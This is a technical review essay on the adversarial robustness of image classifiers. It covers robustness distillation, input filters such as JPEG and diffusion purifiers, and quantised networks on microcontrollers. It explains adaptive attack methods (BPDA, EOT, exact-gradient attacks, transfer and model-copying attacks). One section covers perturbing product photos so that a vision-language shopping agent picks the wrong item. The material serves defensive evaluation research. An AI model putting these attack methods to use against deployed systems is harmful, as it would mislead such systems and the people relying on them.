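They report that their method needs 60 times fewer GPU hours than RSLAD for 50 devices. That seems too high, because replacing 50 separate runs with one shared run can save more than a factor of 50 only if the shared run takes less time than a single separate one, and this shared run trains the teacher for 300 epochs and the students for 360. The comparison may count work that the separate students could share, such as training the teacher, once for each student. The method should still save considerable GPU time for a large range of devices, but a company with only two or three would save much less.

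### Passing on certified robustness

Distillation can avoid adversarial examples altogether when the aim is a certificate from randomised smoothing. Since the certified radius depends only on the network's answers to noisy copies, a student that matches the teacher on noisy pictures inherits its radius, and nobody has to search for the worst change. Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati (2022), in *Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer*, use this in a method called Certified Robustness Transfer (CRT). For each training picture, it draws Gaussian noise η and minimises

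‖T(x + η) − S(x + η)‖₂

Distillation adds only one forward pass through the teacher to ordinary noise training. The methods that produce larger certified radii take much longer. On a ResNet-110, Vaishnavi and colleagues found that SmoothMix took 5 times as long as ordinary training, MACER 21 times and SmoothAdv 46 times.

IBM Research's *Improving the efficiency of adversarial robustness defenses*, which describes the same work for a general audience, argues that researchers have focused on making robust models and neglected the expense of maintaining them. Companies replace their models as architectures improve and data changes, and they normally have to repeat the robust training each time. CRT does the slow training once and reuses the result.

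On CIFAR-10, Vaishnavi and colleagues trained a ResNet-110 with SmoothMix, then used it to teach three newer architectures through CRT. Training those three with SmoothMix took 96.21 hours on one graphics card, while CRT took 11.70, about an eighth as long. Including the 19 hours spent training the ResNet-110, the totals are 115 and 31 hours, which makes CRT a little under four times faster. The speedup grows with every further generation that reuses the same teacher.

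The students lost no certified robustness in this experiment. At a noise level of 0.25, the newest architecture certified 59.36% of test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 with CRT and 56.36% with SmoothMix. Robustness also didn't decline steadily when each student was used as the teacher of the next. The average certified radius, which counts misclassified images as zero, was 0.558, 0.570 and 0.559 over three generations.

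Distillation saved time even when the teacher had to be trained first. Vaishnavi and colleagues trained a small ResNet-20 with SmoothMix and used it to teach a ResNet-110. Training both networks took 10 hours, compared with 19 for training the ResNet-110 directly with SmoothMix, and the average certified radius was 0.540 instead of 0.550.

A weak teacher limits the student much more on ImageNet, where they used a ResNet-18 to teach a larger ResNet-50:

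| Method used to train the teacher | Teacher's average radius | CRT student | Same student trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothAdv | 0.684 | 0.684 | 0.820 |
| SmoothMix | 0.653 | 0.661 | 0.799 |
| MACER | 0.574 | 0.576 | 0.653 |

Vaishnavi and colleagues emphasise that the students match their teachers. But the students also fall 12 to 17% short of what direct training achieves with the same network, so most of the benefit of the larger architecture is lost. A company that upgrades to a much better network would eventually have to repeat the slow direct training or give up this improvement.

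The saving is also eightfold only in comparison with SmoothMix. Consistency regularisation, a simpler method, trains the network to give similar outputs on two noisy copies of each picture. It needs no teacher, and Vaishnavi and colleagues acknowledge that it can certify more than MACER and SmoothAdv with much less training. CRT also doesn't reduce the computation needed for certificates.

CRT fails with teachers trained for deterministic certificates, which bound the network's output by calculation instead of sampling. When Vaishnavi and colleagues tried a teacher trained with one such method, CROWN-IBP, the teacher's average radius under smoothing was only 0.064, and the student's was 0.065.

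AD-CERT, a method from Melis and colleagues, transfers robustness in a way that does suit deterministic certificates. It adds a second term to the distillation loss. To compute this term, interval bound propagation carries the lowest and highest possible values of every input through the network, layer by layer, and training penalises the worst output within the resulting range. The student has the same architecture as the teacher, so the method doesn't make the model smaller. AD-CERT produces certificates for ℓ∞ changes, which randomised smoothing covers poorly, and the network needs only one pass per prediction.

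The teacher had no useful certificates of its own, since the verification program couldn't certify any of the first ten pictures within 1,000 seconds each. The students' certificates came at the expense of clean accuracy:

| CIFAR-10 budget | Teacher: clean / AutoAttack | Student: clean / AutoAttack | Student: certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 88.67% / 72.41% | 79.21% / 68.39% | 65.08% |
| 8/255 | 73.55% / 41.99% | 53.69% / 36.69% | 35.84% |

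The teacher contributes only a small part of this. At 8/255, the best earlier method without distillation certified 35.41% on the same kind of network, less than half a percentage point below AD-CERT. SortNet, a specialised network of the same general kind as LipNeXt-2B, certified 40.39% without a teacher.

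## Testing input preprocessing with attacks designed against it

Distillation only produces a robust student if it trains on adversarial examples, but an input filter needs no training and leaves the classifier unchanged. It alters each image before classification to try to remove whatever an attacker has added. The best-known example is JPEG compression, which almost all image software already includes. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) applied JPEG compression to the inputs of an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Its accuracy was 70.30% on clean images and 60.76% at 8/255 against an attack built without the filter. Against the best attack that took the filter into account, its accuracy was 0.24%.

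### How a filter can remove a perturbation

JPEG divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns. It then rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of some step Q, which can erase an attack. If the clean value lies a distance r from the nearest multiple, any change smaller than Q/2 − r disappears. With Q = 16 and r = 3, a change of 4 has no effect, but a change of 6 can carry the value past the halfway point, and rounding then turns it into a change of 16.

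*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested how much of JPEG's protection this explains. For each attacked picture, Lin, Guo and colleagues, a different team from the one that proposed the Laplace bridge, calculated the share of pattern strengths that should round back to their clean values. Models did better on pictures with a higher share, but the correlation was weak (0.19 on photographs containing text and 0.26 on shopping pages).

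Reducing the bit depth rounds the colour values directly. Three bits per value leave eight levels, about 36 apart on the 0–255 scale. If an attacker adds 8 to every value, nearly four values in five round to the same level as before and the rest jump by 36, so the average change is still 8. Rounding therefore disrupts a perturbation designed without regard to it, but an attacker who knows the boundaries between levels can choose which values to push across them.

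Blur replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbourhood, so it cancels changes that alternate from pixel to pixel but preserves smooth ones. Random resizing shifts the picture slightly relative to the network's input grid, which disrupts patterns that depend on exact positions. Added noise masks weak patterns but also makes the picture harder to classify. Each method works because the attacker optimised the perturbation for a different input from the one the classifier receives.

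### Obfuscated gradients, BPDA and EOT

An attacker who knows about the filter will try to run PGD through the filter and the classifier together. This often fails at first, because rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere and a random filter gives a different gradient each time. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) named this problem obfuscated gradients and divided it into three kinds. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because of a step such as rounding. Stochastic gradients vary with the defence's random choices. Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when a defence repeats a computation so many times that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows without limit. In all three cases, much as with defensive distillation, adversarial examples still exist, but the gradient doesn't reliably lead the attack to them.

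The standard answer to shattered gradients is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Let g be the filter and f the classifier. A filter is supposed to leave the picture looking the same, so g(x) ≈ x, and the attacker can treat the filter's derivative as 1:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

At each step, the attacker passes the picture through the real filter, computes the classifier's gradient on the result, and uses that gradient to change the unfiltered picture. Each step is slightly wrong, but the errors matter little over many steps. If the filter changes pictures too much for this to work, the attacker can train a smooth network to imitate the filter and use that network's gradient instead. Räber and colleagues trained such a network for their most damaging attack on JPEG.

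For random defences, the attacker uses expectation over transformation (EOT). Let t be a random transformation. The gradient of the average output equals the average of the gradients:

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))]

The attacker therefore draws several transformations at each step, averages their gradients and moves in the direction of the average. This produces a perturbation that works against most of the transformations the defence might choose. Athalye and colleagues found that ten draws were enough for one defence that randomly switches off parts of the network.

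They also list signs that a defence is only obscuring its gradients. Single-step attacks may do better than iterative ones, or attacks without gradients may do better than those with them. Random search may find adversarial examples where PGD finds none. Accuracy may not drop when the budget grows, or may stay above zero when the change is unlimited. Räber and colleagues tested Hyperprior, a neural compression model that clearly shows the second sign. At 8/255, PGD through the filter left accuracy at 78.72%, almost the same as on clean pictures. An attack that ignored the filter reduced it to 27.16%, and one that used an imitation network reduced it to 0.02%.

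### The 2018 case study

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at the ICLR 2018 machine-learning conference. None had a proof of robustness, but their developers argued that they withstood white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues designed attacks that broke six of these seven completely and one partly, within the perturbation budgets the developers had chosen. The table shows four defences that alter the input.

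| Defence | How it alters the input | Developers' test | Under BPDA or EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input transformations (ImageNet) | JPEG, fewer bits, cropping and rescaling, or rebuilding parts of the picture | over 60% for the best | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | changes size and position at random | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| Thermometer encoding (CIFAR-10) | turns each colour value into a row of on/off switches | 50% | 0% |
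| PixelDefend (CIFAR-10) | moves the picture towards one that a generative model finds more likely | 46% | 9% |

The developers of random resizing had dismissed an attack over many of its random patterns as computationally impossible, but EOT needs only a sample of the patterns at each step.

Both defences that didn't obscure their gradients were forms of adversarial training. The better one kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255, and Athalye and colleagues couldn't disprove its developers' claims.

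### A shopping agent

More recently, Lin and colleagues applied the same test to an AI agent that reads web pages as pictures. The agent uses Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model, to choose the product a user asked for from a page with five product cards. It chooses correctly on 93% of clean pages. The attacker tries to make the agent choose a particular wrong card by altering the photograph on that card, changing each colour value by up to 64/255. Changes of this size are visible, but two human annotators identified the products at least as accurately as in clean photographs.

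The unaware attacker is a grey-box attacker, who doesn't know the defence. Lin and colleagues prepared eight attacks on the undefended model and scored each defence on whichever attack did the most damage to a given page. Five use smooth patterns. The other three are optimised to survive random compression, rescaling, noise and blur, which makes them realistic for a shopping site, since websites routinely process the pictures sellers upload. Halving a photograph's size, compressing it and enlarging it again reduced the smooth patterns' successes from 41 of 60 pages to 2, and those of the other three attacks from 37 to 31.

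The informed attacker also knows the defence and optimises the attack through it on the page in question. This attacker uses BPDA for JPEG and averages over two noise draws at each step for random defences. The table gives accuracy with 95% intervals. It includes several diffusion purifiers, which add noise to the picture and then use a diffusion model to remove it, in the hope of removing the perturbation too.

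| Defence | Attacked pages | Points lost on clean pages | Unaware attacker | Informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 60 | 3.0 | 40.0% (28.3–51.7) | 8.3% (1.7–16.7) |
| Noise, standard deviation 16/255 | 60 | 3.4 | 39.6% (28.3–51.3) | 12.1% (5.0–20.0) |
| DC-4, a four-step purifier | 60 | 3.0 | 87.5% (79.2–94.2) | 57.5% (45.0–70.0) |
| DC-4+, the same with more noise | 60 | 5.3 | 89.2% (81.7–95.8) | 80.8% (70.8–90.0) |
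| Purifier with one fixed noise level | 60 | 4.0 | 85.0% (75.0–93.3) | 50.8% (38.3–63.3) |
| SSNI, which estimates the noise it needs | 20 | 2.5 | 45.0% (25.0–65.0) | 30.0% (10.0–50.0) |
| DiffCAP, which decides when to stop adding noise | 20 | 1.0 | 25.0% (10.0–45.0) | 10.0% (0.0–25.0) |

With JPEG or added noise, the agent does worse against the informed attacker than if it picked a card at random, which would be right 20% of the time. These defences reached 40% against the unaware attacker almost entirely because that attacker didn't know about them. DC-4 loses 30 points but still does much better than either, and the difference is far too large to be due to chance, even with 60 pages.

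The figures for informed attackers are upper bounds, and there are reasons to think a better attack would lower them. Tripling the number of attack steps and adding a restart lowered the fixed-level purifier's accuracy by 15 points on 20 pages. DC-4 lost only 2.5 points, but it started at 97.5%, far above its 57.5% in the main test. The check must have used easier pages or only part of the attack, so it gives little reassurance about the main figure. In another check on ten pages, DC-4's accuracy was 70% at 8/255 and 75% at 24/255. Accuracy should never rise with the attack budget, although a five-point difference on ten pages means little.

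DC-4+ looks like the best choice in the table. It adds more noise to the parts of the page that DC-4 treats lightly. Compared with DC-4, it loses another 2.3 points of clean accuracy but gains 23 points of accuracy against the informed attacker. But Lin and colleagues didn't report results for the longer attack on DC-4+, so its 80.8% is less certain than it looks.

The more elaborate ways of choosing the noise don't seem to help. Divide-and-Conquer (DC) puts extra noise on the parts of a picture that the model attends to. Removing this feature from DC-4 made no clear difference to its accuracy against the unaware attacker, which was 84.2% without it. SSNI chooses a noise level for each part of the page, but its estimator rated the attacked photographs as almost normal. A fixed level that reduced clean accuracy by the same amount kept 75.0% accuracy under attack, compared with 56.7% for SSNI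 on the same 60 pages. A small organisation that wants a purifier can probably start with a fixed noise level and adjust it.

Purification is much slower than JPEG compression. On an H100, DC-4 takes 1.05 seconds to purify a shopping page once, while the official 200-step version takes 45.57 seconds and is about equally robust against the unaware attacker. The agent combines four purifications for each decision, which takes about four seconds with DC-4 and three minutes with the official version. Shrinking the page to the diffusion model's native 256 by 256 pixels reduces the time for one purification to 0.29 seconds but makes small print unreadable. On questions about text in photographs, shrinking the picture lowered clean accuracy by 35.7 points, while purifying it in tiles at full size lowered it by 4.0.

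JPEG compression looks better against smaller perturbations, at least until the attacker anticipates it. On 126 photographs with questions about text, JPEG at quality 20 kept accuracy at 66.9% with a perturbation size of 8/255, against a set of attacks that were not designed for any quality below 60. Adding one attack that was also designed for lower qualities reduced accuracy to 57.1%, even though the attacker still didn't know which quality the defender used. With no defence, accuracy against this larger set of attacks was 22.8%.

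### Diffusion purifiers and exact gradients

Diffusion purifiers have repeatedly lost accuracy under more careful attacks. An exact gradient through a hundred denoising steps is hard to compute because an ordinary program has to store everything the network calculated at every step, which can exceed a graphics card's memory, so earlier evaluations used approximate gradients. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, store only the picture after each step and recalculate the rest when needed. In their tests, memory use stays constant and the attack takes about twice as long.

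They applied this to DiffPure, an influential purifier from 2022, with 20 random draws per attack step. On 510 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, DiffPure kept 42.75% accuracy, compared with the 70.64% its developers reported. On 100 ImageNet images at 4/255 with a ResNet-50, it kept 22%, compared with a reported 40.93%. The samples are small and differ from the original ones, but the drops are much too large for sampling to explain.

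The result depends heavily on how the attack approximates the filter's gradient. DiffPure still scored 86.08% on CIFAR-10 under BPDA, which had defeated the 2018 filters. BPDA treats the filter's derivative as 1, which gives the attack a poor direction because diffusion purifiers redraw much of the picture. A purifier based on an energy model, which repeatedly nudges the picture towards more typical ones, scored 49.80% under BPDA and 6.08% under exact gradients. A developer who tried only BPDA and reported the result as an adaptive attack would badly overestimate both defences.

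Randomness can also make a defence look weaker than it is. If an attacker tries many perturbations and counts the first one that fools a single random purification, some of the successes are luck. Du and colleagues took adversarial examples from an earlier attack, DiffAttack, and classified each one by combining 50 purifications. Accuracy was 61.57%, compared with the 46.88% originally reported for DiffAttack. The 42.75% for DiffPure comes from the stricter procedure, so luck doesn't explain it.

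### The case for realistic compression

Räber and colleagues make the best case for a purifier that is both fast and hard to attack. They tested neural compression models, which learn to encode a picture in less data and reconstruct it. Some are trained only to stay close to the original, and they produce blurry textures. Others are also trained to make the result look like a real photograph. Such a model may discard the exact pattern of leaves on a tree and generate another plausible one, which leaves less of the attacker's pattern in place. The reconstructed picture is also more like the ones the classifier learned from.

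One of the models, CRDR, has a setting for realism, so Räber and colleagues could vary realism while changing little else. They put CRDR in front of a ResNet-50 and attacked 5,000 ImageNet pictures with PGD through both models.

| CRDR setting | Attack steps | Clean accuracy | At 4/255 | At 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low realism | 10 | 46.14% | 16.24% | 8.56% |
| High realism | 10 | 62.02% | 36.10% | 24.36% |
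| Low realism | 400 | 46.14% | 7.68% | 1.52% |
| High realism | 400 | 62.02% | 19.22% | 6.46% |

Realism seems to help. Part of the advantage comes from better clean accuracy, but at 4/255 the realistic version keeps 31% of its clean accuracy after 400 steps, while the other keeps 17% of its own. CRDR is also fast, processing 100 pictures in 1.5 seconds on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, while one diffusion purifier takes more than an hour. With CRDR, the whole system takes four times as long as the classifier alone.

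CRDR's protection is modest, and Räber and colleagues' main comparison overstates it. They compare CRDR's 35.88% accuracy at a budget of 4/255 with 33.20% and 28.04% for two adversarially trained networks, but these results are for ten attack steps. CRDR loses almost half its accuracy between 10 and 400 steps, while adversarially trained networks lose far less under longer attacks, as Bartoldson and colleagues' 40-step tests showed. After 400 steps, CRDR would probably rank well below both networks. It is also far below the 46.69% average for the ImageNet models on RobustBench at the same budget.

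Räber and colleagues argue that the remaining robustness isn't just due to obscured gradients, because the loss varies about as irregularly with realism as without it. This suggests that realism adds no new obstruction, but in both cases the loss is roughly six times as irregular as for the bare classifier. Accuracy at 8/255 was also still falling, from 7.46% at 200 steps to 6.46% at 400. A better attack may therefore remove some of the apparent robustness.

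### Filters and adversarial training on similar networks

The DiffPure result can be compared fairly directly with adversarial training, because Du and colleagues used a WideResNet-28-10, the same architecture as two of the adversarially trained models described earlier. With DiffPure, an ordinary version of this network keeps 42.75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Huang and colleagues' adversarially trained versions keep 63.35% and 67.31% under AutoAttack, and even Pan and Yao's much smaller ResNet-18 keeps 50.49%. The tests used different attacks and images, and the two adversarially trained WideResNets had synthetic training data, but with a gap of more than 20 points, adversarial training is almost certainly the stronger defence.

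Adding input preprocessing to an adversarially trained network doesn't add to its robustness and can reduce it. Räber and colleagues put CRDR in front of 11 leading models from RobustBench, and robust accuracy fell in every case. Athalye and colleagues found that PixelDefend added nothing to an adversarially trained classifier, and that thermometer encoding made one worse. A network with both the encoding and adversarial training kept 30% accuracy under attack, while adversarial training alone kept about 50%. The network with the encoding had trained against a weak attack designed for it, so it never learned to resist a strong one.

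Adversarially training a small model may take only a few hours. In *BiRQA*, Gushchin, Vatolin and Antsiferova (2026) give figures for a 5.5-million-parameter model that compares a distorted picture with the original and predicts how people would rate its quality. They measure its performance by rank correlation with human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Training | Time | Clean pictures | Under AutoAttack, 8/255 |
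|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 105 minutes | 0.954 | 0.350 |
| Adversarial, original ratings as labels | 218 minutes | 0.902 | 0.357 |
| Adversarial, adjusted ratings | 205 minutes | 0.907 | 0.560 |
| Adversarial, ranked against clean pictures | 259 minutes | 0.941 | 0.597 |

The best version takes about two and a half hours longer to train than the ordinary one and performs almost as well on clean pictures. The second row shows a problem that arises outside classification. A small perturbation doesn't change whether a picture shows a horse, but it can slightly lower the picture's quality, so the original rating is no longer quite right. Gushchin and colleagues' method, in the last row, avoids this by requiring only that an attacked picture be ranked between clean pictures with slightly lower and slightly higher ratings.

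### MOAT and the appeal of a complicated filter

Developers still propose defences that rely on the properties Athalye and colleagues learned to work around. *MOAT* (Goyal, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that applies random resizing, a median filter and JPEG compression in turn. It defends against an unusual attack, which tries to waste computation without changing the label. Vision transformers divide a picture into patches, and some save work by dropping patches that seem unimportant. DeSparsify, an existing attack, alters the picture so that nearly every patch seems important.

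Goyal and colleagues tested MOAT on 500 ImageNet pictures at 8/255. In the DeiT-Small network, dropping patches reduces the computation per picture from 4.54 to 3.12 billion operations. The attack raises it to 3.98 billion, and MOAT lowers it to 3.26 billion. By their measure, MOAT cuts the attack's success from 60.6% to 7.5%, while each of the three filters alone leaves it between 15.4% and 32.1%.

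They argue that random resizing creates uncertainty for the attacker and that JPEG makes gradients harder to use, and they expect the combination to make adaptive attacks more difficult. But the attacker in their threat model knows the network and how it drops patches, and DeSparsify targets only the network and its patch dropping. EOT handles random resizing. BPDA handles JPEG and should handle a mild median filter, because the filter's output is close to its input. Both techniques apply whether the attacker wants a wrong label or more computation. Athalye and colleagues note that a combination of defences is usually not much stronger than its strongest part. An attack designed against the preprocessing would therefore probably regain much of the effectiveness that DeSparsify loses to it, though this is only a prediction.

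MOAT also makes models much less accurate on clean images. DeiT-Small drops from 83.5% to 76.5%, and the smaller DeiT-Tiny from 79.0% to 67.4%. A milder setting keeps DeiT-Small at 79.1% but raises the attack's success rate to 12.1%, which seems a better trade-off.

A simpler defence against this particular attack is for the developer to limit the number of patches the network keeps. Goyal and colleagues object that a fixed limit may discard useful patches from complicated pictures and requires changing the network. Both objections are fair, but the limit caps the computation whatever the attacker knows or does.

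### What secrecy is worth

Athalye and colleagues accept that some details of a defence can stay secret, but they think a convincing threat model should at least let the attacker know the architecture and training method, and send queries. An attacker may not even need to know which filter a company uses. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built adversarial examples through one public diffusion purifier with three denoising steps, then tried them on eight other purifiers without any queries or adjustments. They used 500 pictures at 4/255, and the attacker knew the classifier, a ResNet-50.

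| Purifier in use | Ordinary PGD succeeds | Attack through the public purifier succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging filter | 31.4% | 94.2% |
| Noise and blur | 32.8% | 96.2% |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 19.4% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 6.0% | 63.6% |
| MimicDiffusion | 24.8% | 80.8% |
| ContrastDiff | 5.0% | 58.0% |
| Divide-and-Conquer | 6.0% | 69.6% |
| SSNI | 6.2% | 91.2% |

Wang and colleagues report that the attack's average success rate rose from 25.7% to 80.4%, but these averages include the classifier with no purifier. For the eight purifiers alone, the rate rose from 16.5% to 79.5%. Depending on the purifier, between 2% and 13% of the pictures would have been misclassified without any attack, so the true effect is slightly smaller, but it is still very large for an attacker who has only guessed that some kind of purifier is present. The attack took 2.3 minutes per picture.

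An attacker does better to build attacks through a strong public purifier, because a perturbation that survives it usually survives weaker ones too. Attacks built through a simple averaging filter succeeded on only 7.4% of pictures behind DiffPure. Switching between purifiers at random is therefore less useful, since one perturbation can work on most of them. There is also some doubt about DC-4's 87.5% on the shopping pages, because all the unaware attacks in that test came from the undefended model and none was designed to survive a diffusion purifier.

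Keeping the classifier secret seems to protect much more than keeping the filter secret. When Wang and colleagues built PGD attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 and tried them on three other architectures with no filter, only 2.8% succeeded at 4/255. The best of seven attack methods reached 14.3% at that size but 71.9% at 16/255, so a secret model gives little protection if the attacker can make larger changes. Many small organisations can't use this protection because they download a public model and add a private filter.

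Concealing which robust model is in use doesn't help much either. Wang and colleagues tested LLaVA with three adversarially trained image encoders, including FARE and SimCLIP. Against the FARE version, attacks built on that same version succeeded on 13.8% of questions at 4/255, and attacks built on the SimCLIP version succeeded on 11.8%. Unlike with the filters, both rates are low. FARE's protection comes mostly from the encoder itself, so it remains when the attacker knows which encoder is in use.

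The effort needed to attack a filter also gives it some protection, since few attackers have the skill to write an adaptive attack for an obscure defence. AI agents are reducing that effort. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures how often such agents can break published defences without human help. One agent broke 75% of defences written as simplified exercises but only 13% of those in researchers' original code. A stronger model broke 21% of the original ones. Language models have become much better at programming since these early 2025 results, so current agents would probably break considerably more.

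## Measurements on small devices

A defence on a small device has to fit in memory and run fast enough, as well as resist an attacker who knows about it. Many cameras and sensors run networks whose numbers have been rounded to 8 bits to save memory. Some researchers have found that this rounding makes networks harder to attack, but most of the apparent robustness disappears when the attacker builds adversarial examples on an unrounded network. Adversarially trained networks seem to keep their robustness after rounding, and the training doesn't slow the device down. PatchBlock, a filter against malicious stickers, runs in a fraction of a second on small Nvidia boards, but its developers tested it only with stickers designed for undefended networks.

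### Memory, time and power

Microcontrollers are single-chip computers found in products such as doorbells and industrial sensors. Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, report that one common family, the STM32F4, has at most 384 KB of working memory and 2 MB of permanent storage. The smallest student in the distillation experiments has 1 million parameters and needs 4 MB at the usual 32 bits per weight, so it fits in permanent storage only after rounding to 8 bits, which reduces it to 1 MB. A ResNet-18, with 11 million parameters, is too large even at 8 bits.

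Microcontrollers typically have a single core, so they can't process many copies of an input in parallel. Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TinyML*, timed an 8-bit CIFAR-10 network on three development boards. Based on their totals, one prediction takes about 0.24 seconds on the slowest board, the NUCLEO-F401RE, and 0.04 seconds on the fastest, the NUCLEO-H743ZI2. At those speeds, randomised smoothing with 100,000 copies would take almost seven hours per picture on the slowest board and about an hour on the fastest.

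A Raspberry Pi is far more powerful but still takes minutes to certify one picture. Nvidia's Jetson boards add a graphics processor. The Orin Nano has six ordinary processor cores and up to 1,024 graphics cores, and the larger Orin has twice as many of each. A defence can run on the ordinary cores while the network runs on the graphics processor, as PatchBlock does.

### How rounding affects an attack

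Quantisation stores numbers in fewer bits. For a value x between 0 and 1 and a width of n bits, one common version is

Q(x, n) = round((2ⁿ − 1)x) / (2ⁿ − 1)

Eight bits give 256 levels, and two bits give four: 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. As with JPEG, rounding to these levels can erase an attacker's change or enlarge it. In a 2-bit network, a change from 0.40 to 0.45 disappears, but a change from 0.49 to 0.51 becomes a change from 0.33 to 0.67. *David and Goliath* (Costa and Pinto, 2024) reports both effects. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) argues that rounding errors build up from layer to layer and magnify an attack.

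Developers can round the values in a finished network or simulate the rounding during training. Rounding removes the gradient that training needs, so they usually treat its slope as 1, as BPDA does. This is called the straight-through estimator.

Rounding only a network's weights alters the network slightly, but its output still varies smoothly with its input. Rounding the activations, the values that pass between layers, makes the output change in steps. Bernhard and colleagues found that this causes severe gradient masking, and concluded that quantisation offers no robust protection.

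*Defensive Quantization* (2019) describes a clear case of gradient masking. A 2-bit network with adversarial training kept 71.03% accuracy when the attacker had its weights and 61.57% when the attacker didn't. The attacker did less damage with the weights than without them, which is a common sign of gradient masking. The masking came mainly from the function the network applied before rounding. With a different function, accuracy was 48.90% when the attacker had the weights and 59.44% when the attacker didn't, and the network was slightly less robust than its full-precision version.

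### Eight-bit networks under direct and transferred attacks

Even so, later work has reported benefits from low precision. Meyers (2025) concludes in a doctoral thesis, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, that cheap, low-precision hardware can improve robustness without lowering accuracy. Costa and Pinto also describe 8-bit networks as generally more robust, but their results include the comparison needed to check this.

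The experiments, run on NUCLEO-L552ZE-Q boards, tested networks for three tasks: classifying CIFAR-10 pictures, detecting whether a person is present, and identifying diseases of coffee plants. Each network had a 32-bit, a 16-bit and an 8-bit version, rounded after training in the format that TensorFlow Lite Micro uses on microcontrollers. On clean CIFAR-10 pictures, the 32-bit network was 88.3% accurate and the 8-bit one 87.5%.

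The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy under seven attacks. In the third column, each attack queries the 8-bit network itself. In the last column, each attack targets the 32-bit version, and Costa and Pinto then test the 8-bit network on the resulting images.

| Attack | 32-bit network | 8-bit, attacked directly | 8-bit, examples from 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO (uses output probabilities) | 24.7% | 87.5% | 39.6% |
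| Square, ℓ∞ (uses output probabilities) | 6.1% | 82.3% | 29.9% |
| Square, ℓ2 (uses output probabilities) | 47.3% | 67.8% | 56.3% |
| Boundary (uses labels only) | 7.7% | 6.5% | 69.7% |
| GeoDA (uses labels only) | 11.0% | 13.0% | 66.2% |
| Carlini–Wagner, ℓ∞ (uses weights) | 0.0% | not possible | 5.6% |
| AutoAttack (uses weights) | 7.1% | not possible | 9.8% |

The network's 82.3% accuracy under the direct Square attack overstates its protection, because the same attack reduces it to 29.9% when it works on the 32-bit version first. The clearest example of the problem is ZOO, which estimates gradients by changing one input value slightly and measuring the change in the output. On the 8-bit network the output usually stayed the same, so the attack had no gradient to follow and left the pictures unchanged. When Costa and Pinto estimated gradients this way for all three versions, 70% of the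 values were zero for the 32-bit network and 88% for the 8-bit one.

The 8-bit network's robust accuracy is at most 5.6% against an attacker who has the 32-bit version, because the attacker can choose the best method available. Such an attacker is realistic, because when a company rounds a public network, the original is still available to everyone.

Costa and Pinto also argue that rounding moves pictures further from the point where the label changes, because the Boundary attack needed changes with an average ℓ2 length of 1.38 to fool the 8-bit network, compared with 0.19 for the 32-bit one. The larger figure probably reflects how badly the Boundary attack searches a rounded network rather than how far away the nearest adversarial examples are, since transferred Carlini–Wagner examples fooled the 8-bit network on nearly every picture with changes averaging only 0.26.

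### Copying the network first

An attacker without the original network can train a copy of it. Huckelberry and colleagues assume that the attacker has brief physical access to a device, can bypass the camera, and sees only the final label. They sent 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures to the 8-bit network, recorded its labels, and trained an ordinary 32-bit network to reproduce them. The copy agreed with the 8-bit network on about 83% of pictures. They then ran PGD on the copy at 8/255 and gave 1,000 attacked pictures to the 8-bit network.

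| Network | Clean accuracy | FGSM through the copy | PGD through the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8-bit | 85.3% | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 32-bit | 84.8% | 51.1% | 40.2% |
| Person detection, 8-bit | 86.1% | 73.4% | 75.7% |
| Person detection, 32-bit | 86.5% | 75.5% | 74.4% |

The experiment supports their main practical point, that testing with attacks made for ordinary networks can badly underestimate the danger to rounded ones. It also shows that an attacker needs neither the weights nor the output probabilities.

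Their stronger claim, that the attack exploits weaknesses specific to quantised hardware, doesn't follow, because the attack works almost equally well on the 32-bit networks. They point out that other attacks beat theirs at full precision but not at 8 bits. This happens because rounding disrupts those other attacks, so it doesn't show that the 8-bit network has a weakness of its own.

Their comparison with earlier attacks is also uneven. They report reducing accuracy by over 20 points more than any attack that uses output probabilities, but their budget was 8/255, while Costa and Pinto's ℓ∞ Square attack changed values by only about 3/255. They also compare only with Costa and Pinto's direct attacks, leaving out the transferred ones, which had already brought an 8-bit network's accuracy below 10%. The idea of adapting attacks to rounding was not new either, since *Improved Gradient based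 Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* dates from 2020.

Huckelberry and colleagues suggest that the attack did less damage to person detection because a task with two classes has a simpler boundary. This is unlikely to be the main reason, because Costa and Pinto's transferred AutoAttack examples cut an 8-bit person detector's accuracy from 91.0% to 2.2%. Poor copying seems a better explanation, since the copies of the person detector were only 70–72% accurate, while the original was 85.6% accurate in the same comparison.

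Copying the model takes 3.4 hours on the slowest board and half an hour on the fastest. On the same boards, the ℓ∞ Square attack would need 67.8 and 9.3 hours respectively for 1,000 pictures. The paper also gives a 30.8-fold saving for person detection, but this divides a CIFAR-10 time by a person-detection time. The two times for the same task give a factor of 20. The Square attack uses about 1,000 queries per picture, so copying needs fewer queries only when attacking more than about 50 pictures.

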